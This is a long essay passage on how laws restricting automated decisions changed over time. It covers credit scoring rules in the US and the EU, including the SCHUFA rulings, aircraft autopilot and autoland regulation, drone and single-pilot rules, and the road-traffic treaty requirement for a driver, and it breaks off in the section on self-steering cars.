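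The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 regulated the lending decision itself, with the aim of preventing discrimination. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency now responsible for the Act, it at first prohibited discrimination only by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Office of Management and Budget described the purpose of these amendments as prohibiting discrimination in credit in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 6516* (1976), a memorandum advising President Gerald Ford to sign them. The amendments also entitled refused applicants to a statement of reasons.

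The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to carry out the Act, and the CFPB took it over in 2011. The regulation's official commentary, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), applies it to "all methods of credit evaluation", whether a person or a scoring system judges the applicant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scoring was once illegal. According to *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, from the trade site BankersOnline, banks may automate credit decisions even with a system that fails the regulation's test of statistical soundness.

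The regulation does prohibit lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. Lenders also may not consider whether the applicant has a telephone listing, although they may ask whether there is a telephone in the home.

Two provisions come closer to restricting statistical reasoning itself. A lender may not use "aggregate statistics" about how likely a group of people is to have children. If it assesses how reliable someone's part-time earnings, alimony or retirement benefits are, it must consider that person's circumstances, not figures for a group. It can avoid this duty by scoring the applicant's total income without assessing its reliability. Neither provision requires a human to evaluate the applicant.

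Age is the one case in which the law distinguishes between a formula and a person, and it gives the formula more freedom. Congress allowed lenders to score age directly if their system was "demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a system must meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable recent period.
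2. The developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts down.
3. The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

The regulation calls everything else a "judgmental system", which oddly includes a computer program that fails the test and involves no human judgment.

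A sound scorecard may give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old, as long as applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. A loan officer may not refuse a 60-year-old for being 60, and may consider only how age affects something else, such as whether the applicant's income will continue after retirement until the loan ends. The rules probably differ because a lender can check a formula's treatment of age against repayment records, whereas nobody can easily check an officer's hunch about older people. Article 22 of the GDPR rests on the opposite assumption, that an individual needs protection from the formula and that a person can provide it.

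### ZIP codes and the bill of 1979

A lender can easily leave race out of a scorecard, but leaving out every proxy for race is much harder. Many American neighbourhoods are segregated, so an applicant's ZIP code may reveal their race even though the lender is not allowed to ask about it.

In June 1979 a Senate banking subcommittee held two days of hearings on S. 15, a bill to prohibit discrimination by geography in the issue and use of credit cards. The bill would have kept credit scoring legal but removed geography as an input. It did not become law, and geography is still not among the prohibited grounds in Regulation B. More than forty years later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 117-349* described a bill that would have added ZIP code and census tract to those grounds, which Congress also did not enact.

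Regulators and courts had to deal with the problem under the general ban on discrimination. In its report on enforcing the Act in 1979, the Justice Department (1980) counted complaints or other information about 135 creditors. In 1979 the retailer Montgomery Ward accepted a consent decree covering its use of ZIP codes and the reasons it gave for refusals, and paid a $175,000 penalty. In *Cherry v. Amoco*, a white woman from a mostly Black part of Atlanta challenged the oil company's use of ZIP codes in scoring applications for its credit card. She lost in 1980 because the court did not accept her statistical evidence that the practice disadvantaged Black applicants. The Federal Reserve was still unsure how its own rules should apply to certain scoring systems, and asked the public about this in *Regulation B amended to clarify definition of creditor* (1979).

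Cherry's claim relied on the "effects test" from employment law. Under this test, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender has no legitimate business justification for it. The Federal Reserve had accepted the test when it revised Regulation B in 1977, and the test gave applicants a way to challenge inputs that Congress had not listed.

The CFPB abolished the test in the rule it published in April 2026. It argued that the Act contains no language about effects, unlike the statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims, and that the Federal Reserve had relied solely on legislative history. That history is strong evidence for the test, however. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named the leading employment case as a guide.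 The CFPB has the stronger argument about the text, but its critics have better evidence of what Congress expected. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticized the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Using a neutral input now breaches the Act only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A plaintiff in Cherry's position would have to prove that Amoco used ZIP codes with that intent, and a lender that chose them because they predict default will usually have a defence. Mortgage applicants can still bring claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015.

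### What a refusal letter tells the applicant

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, requires the reasons for a refusal by a scoring program to match the factors actually scored. If the applicant passes the scorecard and an officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a borderline score sends the application to an officer who refuses it, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the officer's review.

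A scorecard doesn't produce reasons by itself, because every fact contributes to the total. The commentary suggests that the lender choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, compared either with people who scored at or just above the cut-off or with all applicants.

Both methods rank the unpaid debt as the baker's largest shortfall, at 40 points on one and 45 on the other, but they differ on the second largest. Compared with people just above the cut-off, it is debts as a share of income, at 6 points. Compared with all applicants, it is time in business, at 9 points. A letter based on either method would be lawful, though the first would give the baker a reason to pay off some debt and the second a reason to wait.

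Such a letter is most useful when an input is wrong. The baker learns from it that an unpaid debt caused the refusal, and from the notice under the 1970 Act which bureau reported the debt. The baker can then get a free copy of the file and dispute the entry. The letter is much less useful when the input is right but the applicant objects to its weight, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough even if the problem was that the applicant had moved recently. The lender must still give its real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

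The baker has no general federal right to have a person look at the application again. But if an applicant asks, a lender that considers credit history must also consider information suggesting that the history doesn't reflect the applicant's creditworthiness.

The duty to give reasons also limits the lender's choice of model. A clerk with five facts and a table of points could work out the reasons for a refusal. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables, and the lender may not know which of them led to a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender that could not identify its reasons could not lawfully use the model to refuse people, which brought the disclosure rule close to a ban on inexplicable models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist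 when none of them fitted.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among nearly 70 guidance documents that the bureau revoked that month, according to *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a list by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm also notes that the bureau dropped most of its enforcement actions. But the duty that the circulars interpreted comes from the Act and Regulation B, and it remains. Under the official commentary, reasons must still "accurately describe" the factors considered. A lender that ticks the nearest box on a checklist still breaks the rule, as it did in 2023, but it now has less reason to expect the CFPB to object.

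PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November on a Federal Reserve warning that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending. It also reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. That framework will not help people who borrow from nonbank lenders. Colorado has gone beyond notices by adopting Department of Law rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

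### The German view that a score only prepares a decision

In Europe the argument was about whether credit scoring involved an automated decision at all. A German bank typically asks SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, for a score that predicts whether an applicant will repay, then gives the applicant its answer. German law prohibited solely automated decisions, but it was unclear which of the two companies, if either, was making one.

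In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case of a woman who had been refused finance for a car and wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The court held that she could learn which data SCHUFA had used but not how it had weighted them, because the formula was a trade secret. It also said that scoring involved an automated decision only if the lender acted on the score without further substantive review. If a person made the final decision, the score was just one of the things that person considered.

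This reading had a basis in the text, which prohibited decisions and not calculations. But it left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and therefore owed none, and the bank, which had made the decision, didn't know the formula. American law also treats the bureau as a supplier, but it requires the lender to give specific reasons for a refusal. Germany had adopted the same division of roles without a comparable duty to explain each refusal.

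Germany regulated the scores themselves. Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act required a scientifically recognised statistical method and barred lenders from using scores calculated from address data alone. The first rule resembles the American test of statistical soundness. The second resembles the ZIP-code bill of 1979, except that it still allowed an address to count alongside other data.

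### The Court of Justice calls the score a decision

The case that overturned the German view began when a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and correct entries that the applicant said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the weightings. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

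The court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that SCHUFA's credit scoring was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if SCHUFA's customers drew "strongly" on the score when they entered into, carried out or ended a contract. Four lawyers at the firm Covington explain the reasoning in Privacy Laws & Business (2025). The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that a person will pay. The calculation was plainly automated, and it affected people significantly enough if customers relied on it that strongly.

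The risk of a gap in protection was decisive for the court. If Article 22 covered only the bank's answer, a company could avoid it by having one firm calculate the score and another confirm the result. The applicant would then have no way to obtain the logic of the calculation from the firm that knew it. The court closed this gap by attributing the decision to the bureau, whereas the American notice explicitly states that the bureau did not make the decision.

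SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to Article 22. A bureau normally has no contract with the people it scores, so it was debatable whether the contract exception applied. Consent is a doubtful basis when someone needs a flat or a phone. That left the exception for decisions authorised by law. The German government had pointed to section 31, but the Court of Justice seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law and left the question to the Wiesbaden court.

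Whether the ruling applies depends on whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The evidence for that is in the lender's files, so a refused applicant can rarely find out without a lawsuit. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regarded its scores as important but not usually decisive on their own. Some German regional courts have since awarded damages to people with bad scores, while others have dismissed similar claims because the claimant could not show that a particular lender had relied heavily on the score.

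### What the bureau has to explain

Once the score counts as a decision, the applicant is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check worked, and the bureau withheld part of the answer as a trade secret.

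The court held that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Providing an algorithm or a full description of every step would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Privacy Laws & Business complains, with some justification, that the judgment doesn't explain how to describe a procedure and its principles. The judgment does suggest telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

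For the baker, such an explanation might read "with no unpaid debt on file, you would have scored 210 and passed". The American letter would read "unpaid debts on credit file". The European version is more useful because the baker could tell from it whether correcting the record would be enough. It would also expose a refusal based on something trivial. The advantage of the American letter is that lenders must send it to everyone they refuse, or at least tell them they can ask for reasons, while the European explanation of the individual case goes only to people who request it.

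The court ruled that neither side automatically wins a dispute over trade secrets. A bureau that wants to withhold information may have to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the company's interest against the applicant's. This undercuts the approach of the German court in 2014, which had categorically protected the weightings.

### Legislatures respond

In February 2024 the German cabinet approved a bill to give credit scoring the legal basis it now lacked. The bill would have replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, using the exception for decisions authorised by law. It would have allowed scoring, but not with data on health or ethnic origin, an applicant's name, information from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or addresses. A company would also have had to tell people, on request, which criteria had influenced their scores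 most. By excluding addresses, Germany would have adopted the restriction on geography that the United States Senate considered in 1979. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the bill lapsed when the parliament ended.

EU lawmakers had meanwhile approached the subject from consumer law. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. On request, the lender must:

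- give a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- let the applicant comment
- review the assessment and the decision.

If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and that a human assessment is available. The directive also bars lenders from using information from social networks or sensitive data such as health data.

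The most important word in that list is "involves". A lender can try to escape Article 22 by adding an officer who clicks "confirm", but under the directive the applicant can still demand a review. The score may be only one of ten considerations, and nobody has to prove how strongly the bank relied on it. The directive gives this right only to consumers, so it would cover a neighbour borrowing for a kitchen at home, but the baker, who wants an oven for a business, would have to rely on Article 22.

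The directive does not prohibit automated lending but makes it subject to a right to a review. It does not replace Article 22, and a lender must comply with both. Read alone, the directive would look like another step from a ban towards permission with safeguards.

### Whether scoring is a case of erosion

The American record fails the first test because no written rule ever forbade lenders to decide by formula. The notice requirements of 1970 and 1976 added duties to a practice that was already lawful, so they are not the remains of a ban. Regulators did narrow a different prohibition, the one on discrimination, which from 1977 to 2026 also covered neutral inputs with unequal effects. They did so by reinterpreting a statute that Congress had not changed, and no disclosure or attribution rule replaced what they removed.

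Germany is a better example of erosion, which happened there almost entirely through interpretation. The 1995 directive named creditworthiness as one of the personal aspects that a machine alone should not judge. German courts kept the prohibition but found that it did not cover the most common kind of credit assessment. A prohibition that names creditworthiness but lets a bureau's automated score settle most applications has lost much of its use. A defender of the courts could reply that nothing eroded because they had never read the rule more widely, but the prohibition would be just as limited in practice.

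The Court of Justice restored the prohibition's reach in 2023 without any change to the text. It could do so because the prohibition was still law, which suggests that a ban weakened by interpretation is easier to restore than one weakened by amendment. British applicants cannot get the same result from a judge, because Parliament has replaced the general rule. The court's test is less firm than the one in the text, though. A bank that wants to keep its scores outside Article 22 now has a reason to show that its officers often lend to people with bad scores and refuse people with good ones, and only the bank's own records will show whether they do.

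## Aircraft autopilots, automatic landing and pilotless flight

Unlike American credit law, airline regulations did ban a machine, requiring crews to switch off the autopilot at a height specified in feet. This height limit, the rule that makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight, and a treaty article on aircraft that fly without a pilot have different histories, and only the height limit plainly shrank. People who describe aviation as a field where a ban on machines gave way often treat the three as one.

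### How low an airliner may fly on autopilot

An autopilot moves the controls to keep an aircraft on a path the crew has selected. Section 121.579 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) airline regulations restricts autopilot use near the ground. At the start of 1965, crews could not use an autopilot in climb, cruise or descent below 500 feet above the terrain, or below twice the height the aircraft could lose if the autopilot malfunctioned, whichever was higher. They could use it lower on an instrument approach but had to disconnect it before landing.

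The formula allows for the height an aircraft loses when its autopilot fails. If the autopilot pushes the nose down, the aircraft sinks until the pilot notices, disconnects the system and recovers. Manufacturers establish the greatest loss of height and record it in the Airplane Flight Manual, which the regulator approves. An aircraft that could lose 300 feet therefore had a limit of 600 feet, and one that could lose 100 feet had a limit of 500.

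In November 1965 the FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Automatic Pilot* created an exception for landings. An airline could get permission to use an automatic system to touchdown if its manual showed that a malfunction would cause no loss of height, and if the agency found that using the system would not otherwise affect safety. Two industry associations objected that this would exclude systems with small and easily controllable deviations. The agency replied that it did not count a change of height while the pilot took over from the autopilot, but it refused to approve any system in which a fault could cause an unintended movement, "however small".

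The limit for take-off did not change for another 32 years. A working group reviewed it and sent its recommendations to the FAA in October 1993 on the letterhead of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union (FAA, *Report of the Autopilot Engagement Requirements Working Group*, 1993). The FAA adopted the change in its *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997), reasoning that pilots who were not steering by hand could look out for other aircraft and notice malfunctions sooner. The union supported the rule, although pilots had the most to lose if automation made them seem unnecessary. The Civil Aviation Authority also welcomed the change but complained that the FAA had not set detailed airworthiness requirements to go with it.

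By then the rule consisted of an old limit and a growing list of exceptions. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014) rewrote it completely, after a government review found the limits unduly restrictive. The old heights remain the default for every aircraft, so airlines with older equipment were no worse off. An aircraft may go lower if its certified manual supports a lower height, and the FAA may impose a higher one. The height limits do not apply to a landing with an approved automatic system. Each airline still needs its own authorisation, issued as operations specification C071, according to the FAA's *N 8900.252* (2014).

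An autopilot's manual might give a possible altitude loss of 60 feet on approach. In poor weather, once the pilot has seen the runway, the crew may leave that autopilot engaged down to 110 feet, the loss plus 50. In clear weather they may leave it engaged down to 60 feet, because a pilot who can see outside will notice a deviation at once.

The next table shows how the changes apply to a hypothetical airliner. Its autopilot can lose 200 feet in cruise, its manual lets crews engage the autopilot at 100 feet after take-off, and it has an approved automatic landing system.

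| Rule in force | Lowest use after take-off | Lowest use in cruise | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1965 | 500 feet | 500 feet | Pilot disconnects before touchdown |
| From November 1965 | 500 feet | 500 feet | Autopilot to touchdown, if the FAA has authorised the airline |
| From June 1997 | 100 feet, if authorised | 500 feet | Unchanged |
| From April 2014 | 100 feet, if authorised | 500 feet | Unchanged, but the guidance no longer has to come from equipment on the ground |

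This history passes the first two tests for erosion, because a dated rule forbade the conduct and now forbids less of it. But the FAA replaced part of the ban with a permission that depends on proof about a particular machine, not with a disclosure or attribution rule. The reason for the ban also survived, since the height an aircraft might lose still sets the limit. Article 22 of the GDPR never contained a comparable measure of how badly a program might err, so legislators who wanted to relax it had no such measure to test a program against.

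### Proving that an automatic landing is safe enough

British engineers did much of the early work on automatic landing, partly because fog so often closed London's airports. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial passenger flight. By then British regulators had set a target for such systems of no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. They took the risk of a fatal accident in an ordinary landing, roughly one in a million, and required automatic landing to be ten times safer.

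Multiplying a target like this by a fleet's number of landings gives the number of accidents to expect. An airline that makes 200,000 landings a year, all of them automatic, should expect 0.02 fatal accidents a year from this cause, or one every 50 years. Suppose airlines worldwide make 40 million landings a year. If every landing were automatic and each system only just met the target, there would be four fatal accidents a year. If crews used the system for one landing in a hundred, there would be one fatal accident every 25 years. The target was thus tolerable for a system that crews would use mainly in fog. Modern rules for aircraft systems in general are stricter, and allow a catastrophic failure only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

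No manufacturer could fly enough test landings to show that a system has fewer than one fatal accident in ten million landings. If a system completes *n* landings without a fatal accident, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The manufacturer would therefore need 30 million landings without a fatal accident, which would take about 570 years at one landing every ten minutes, day and night.

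Engineers therefore divided the problem into parts that they could measure. One part was how much normal landings varied. They flew a limited number of real landings, recorded where and how hard the wheels touched down, and used the results to check a simulation. They could then run the simulation through far more combinations of wind, aircraft weight and radio error than any test programme could cover.

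They calculated the other part, equipment failure, from the failure rates of components. As an invented example, if a single autopilot channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is fatal only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown, the chance of a failure in that window is 0.001 × 30/3,600, or about 8.3 in a million, which is 83 times the target.

The Trident's designers addressed this with three channels, each calculating the landing separately. If one channel's result differed, the system followed the other two and the landing continued. An accident then required two channels to fail in the same 30 seconds. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of this is about 3 × (8.3 × 10⁻⁶)², or one in five billion.

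That number is optimistic because it assumes that the channels fail independently. If only one failure in a hundred affects all the channels together, through a shared power supply or the same design error, the risk rises to about one in 12 million. That still meets the target, but it uses up more than four-fifths of the allowed risk. A fourth channel would hardly help. Certification therefore involves much more argument about what the channels share than about how reliable each one is.

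Designers also distinguish fail-operational systems, which can complete the landing after a fault, from fail-passive systems, which disconnect without disturbing the flight path and leave the pilot to land or climb away. A crew using a fail-passive system needs to see enough of the runway to take over.

### What certification adds to disclosure

The baker can act on a refusal letter, but airline passengers have no similar remedy. Telling them that a computer will land the aircraft would give them nothing to check, and an explanation after a crash would come too late to protect them.

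Certification requires a system to be examined before it is used. The manufacturer has to produce the evidence, and a regulator with its own engineers decides whether it is sufficient. Approval covers a particular design, so a manufacturer that changes the software may need approval again. The regulator can also withdraw approval, which grounds the aircraft. Under a disclosure rule, by contrast, a manufacturer could comply by honestly stating that its landing system fails once in a thousand landings.

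Certification is only as reliable as the assumptions in the safety analysis. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, and left the system out of their manuals. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Telling pilots about MCAS would have been valuable, so certification doesn't make disclosure redundant. But after the crashes, regulators could ground every 737 MAX until Boeing changed the design, a power that disclosure rules don't give them.

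AI makes the failure analysis harder, because engineers can't list the ways a learned system might fail as they can for a circuit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving towards separate requirements for different uses of AI, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

### The pilot in command

Section 91.3 of the FAA's regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for, and the "final authority" on, the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must report this in writing if the FAA asks. The international rules of the air also make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". A pilot who has handed the controls to a colleague or an autopilot is therefore still responsible for the flight.

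Section 91.3 is an attribution rule, but it didn't replace an American ban on machines holding an aircraft's course. Pilots were using autopilots by the 1930s, and American technical standards for them date from 1947. From early on, the pilot was responsible even when using automation, and the height limit did not change that. When the FAA allowed automatic landing in 1965, the regulations already settled who would answer for the result.

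Section 91.3 also differs from Australia's section 495A, under which a minister is taken to have made decisions that no minister saw. The pilot in command is on board, can disconnect the autopilot, and shares the consequences. These are good conditions for meaningful human involvement, but pilots have still been blamed for failures that began in the automation.

On scheduled American airline flights, a licensed dispatcher on the ground helps to plan the flight. The FAA describes the dispatcher and the pilot in command as sharing "joint responsibility". Both are individuals whose certificates the regulator can take away.

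### A treaty article on aircraft without pilots

Article 8 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in December 1944, forbids an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" to fly without one over a member state unless that state has given special authorisation. The flight must also follow the terms of that authorisation. Each member state undertakes to control pilotless flights in areas open to civil aircraft so that they do not endanger those aircraft.

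The drafters took the substance of the article from a 1929 amendment to an older air treaty, so the rule predates the German flying bombs that began to fall on London six months before the article was adopted. Pilotless flight was largely experimental in 1929. Like the French law of 1978, the rule was written against a machine that hardly existed yet.

Article 8 prohibits pilotless flight over a state's territory unless that state permits it, so it has never been a general ban. It is a rule about sovereignty as much as about machines. A government may refuse every request or grant them all, and the article barely addresses what a government may allow over its own territory.

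Drones raised the question of whether a person flying an aircraft from the ground counts as its "pilot" under Article 8. If so, a drone with a remote pilot would not be flying "without a pilot", and the article would not cover it. In the 2000s, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that administers the convention, treated any aircraft without a pilot in command on board as pilotless. The prohibition therefore still covered remotely piloted drones, whereas the German courts had narrowed the rule on automated decisions by holding that a credit score was not a decision.

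The agency then made authorisation depend on a responsible human. Its standards from 2012 required the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft to hold a certificate, the aircraft to be approved as airworthy and the remote pilot to have a licence. For the foreseeable future, it saw no place in international civil aviation for fully autonomous aircraft that allowed no human intervention. Having a remote pilot is thus one of the conditions for getting permission under Article 8, rather than a way to avoid needing it.

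### From the remote pilot to the company

In the United States, the FAA first applied to drones, almost word for word, its old rule about who answers for a flight. Part 107 of its regulations, in force since 2016 for drones under 55 pounds, requires a remote pilot in command who is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The remote pilot needs a certificate, and someone must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver.

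In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, such as parcel deliveries. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, could fly at or below 400 feet in approved areas. Lower-risk operations would need a permit, and higher-risk ones would need a certificate, which would involve a thorough review. A certified operator would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate of any kind.

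The law firm DLA Piper (2025) called this a corporate responsibility model, because the organisation, rather than an individual, would bear primary responsibility for safety and compliance. Another law firm, Pillsbury, identified it as a key difference from Part 107. Responsibility would therefore move from the person flying to the company that chose the system. Finland similarly shifted responsibility for automated decisions from the official who signs them to the officials who approve the process.

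There is a good case for the change. Software would do nearly all the flying, and a coordinator who watches a screen has no control over how the company maintains its drones or which data services it buys. It would therefore be unrealistic to hold the coordinator responsible for everything. The company also has more money to pay for damage.

Critics have focused on what the public would lose if there were no individual pilot. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the flight school Pilot Institute noted that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training. Pilot Institute warned that companies could invent their own minimal courses for coordinators, and proposed requiring coordinators to hold a remote pilot certificate with an extra qualification. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of transport unions, objected in published comments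 that the proposal set lower standards for managers, aircraft and pilots than traditional commercial aviation does.

Both objections are about competence, which a rule on who pays does not ensure. But the proposal would also require operators to record every flight and report malfunctions that led to flights into unauthorised areas, and manufacturers to test their aircraft against industry standards. Its weak point is that those standards come from industry consensus, and the drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. This may be enough for a drone over a field, but it is a less demanding kind of proof than the Trident's designers had to supply.

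Some drone operators had the opposite complaint. DLA Piper (2025), summarizing the comments, reported that they were worried by the proposal's emphasis on highly automated flight with simplified controls, and listed their concerns under the heading "Prohibition on manual pilot control". Such a prohibition would reverse the rule from which section 121.579 began, because it would restrict control by the human instead of the machine.

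The most contested provision concerns who gives way. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. But crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The pilot of an old aircraft without the equipment would then have a new duty to avoid a small drone that is hard to see.

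The FAA has already missed one deadline for the final rule, which an executive order had set at 1 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) blamed the delay on the dispute over right of way. The FAA had reopened the proposal for comments in January. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The statutory deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. The rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July and was still there on 3 December.

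If the FAA adopts the rule as proposed, it will weaken a modest 2016 prohibition that already allowed waivers. Flights that now need an individual waiver would become routine under listed safeguards. A delivery company would still need Canada's permission under Article 8 to send the same drone there.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

American regulations require at least two pilots on every airline flight, and European rules require two in airline jets. Long-distance crews once also included a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, but airlines dropped each of them as equipment took over the work. Pilots' unions fought the loss of the engineer until a presidential task force accepted two-person crews in 1981. Automation has not reduced the required number of pilots below two.

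In 2021 EASA began a project on having fewer pilots at the controls, and commissioned research on two proposals from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR. In extended minimum crew operations, both pilots would be present for take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight. EASA required either arrangement to be at least as safe as the current two-pilot crew.

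Neither extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) nor single-pilot operations (SiPOs) passed the assessment in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. With current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to the report as quoted by AIN (2025), an aviation news service. The unresolved risks were a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness and the absence of anyone to cross-check, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The last three are risks even with a healthy pilot and a perfect autopilot. A better autopilot does little to replace the second pilot, who is there, like another channel in an automatic landing system, to catch what the first one misses.

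The researchers found that nobody can yet prove that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, though they did not show that it is dangerous. Their finding was enough because the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the change. It applies only to current cockpit designs. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers the idea stalled for now, according to FLYER, but has warned that the motives behind it remain. EASA has said that single-pilot airline flights are not foreseeable in the next decade. Airbus said that it expects a "well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future, which does not specify how many pilots there will be.

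Regulators can also tighten the rules again. For 40 years, the FAA had let some Cessna Citation 500-series jets fly without a second pilot. In September 2026 it ended this exemption, which affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

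A month later, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring a way to bring back single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). The agency could use a supplemental type certificate, its approval of a change to an aircraft's design. Permission to fly alone would then depend on what the modified aircraft had been shown to do, rather than on an exemption that many operators had not complied with.

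## Cars that steer themselves

Aviation regulators set a minimum height for autopilots, and car regulators set a maximum speed for automatic steering. A treaty also required every vehicle to have a driver. Between 2016 and 2026 governments relaxed the limit on automatic steering and the driver requirement, and each country had to decide who answers for a crash when nobody is driving.

### A driver in every vehicle

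The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) sets common traffic rules so that people can drive across borders. Under Article 8, every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", and every driver must "at all times be able to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". The drafters were plainly not thinking of computers, but countries that join the convention must bring their traffic rules into line with it, so a country that allowed driverless cars on its roads risked breaching it.

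The duty to be able to control the vehicle was the first to cause trouble. In 2013 car manufacturers asked UN regulators for new wording because the duty had raised doubts even about driver assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013).

A second, more precise rule applied to manufacturers. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree technical requirements for vehicles. Its *Regulation No 79* (2008), on steering equipment, limited automatic steering to 10 km/h and required it to switch off above 12 km/h, so the system could park a car but not drive it along a street. At higher speeds it could only make brief corrections, such as nudging a drifting car back into its lane, and the driver had to be able to override it at any time.

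The regulation also excluded steering controlled by signals from outside the vehicle, such as roadside beacons. One stated reason was concern about "responsibility for the primary control of the vehicle", much like the French worry in 1977 about a flight from responsibility.

The speed limit was a clear prohibition that a test engineer could check with a speedometer. Whether the convention was also a ban is disputed. According to a paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, driving that let a person attend to other things had to be regarded as unlawful, or at least problematic, until the law changed in 2016 and 2017. The British Department for Transport disagreed in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), saying that the convention had always been flexible enough to allow automated vehicles.

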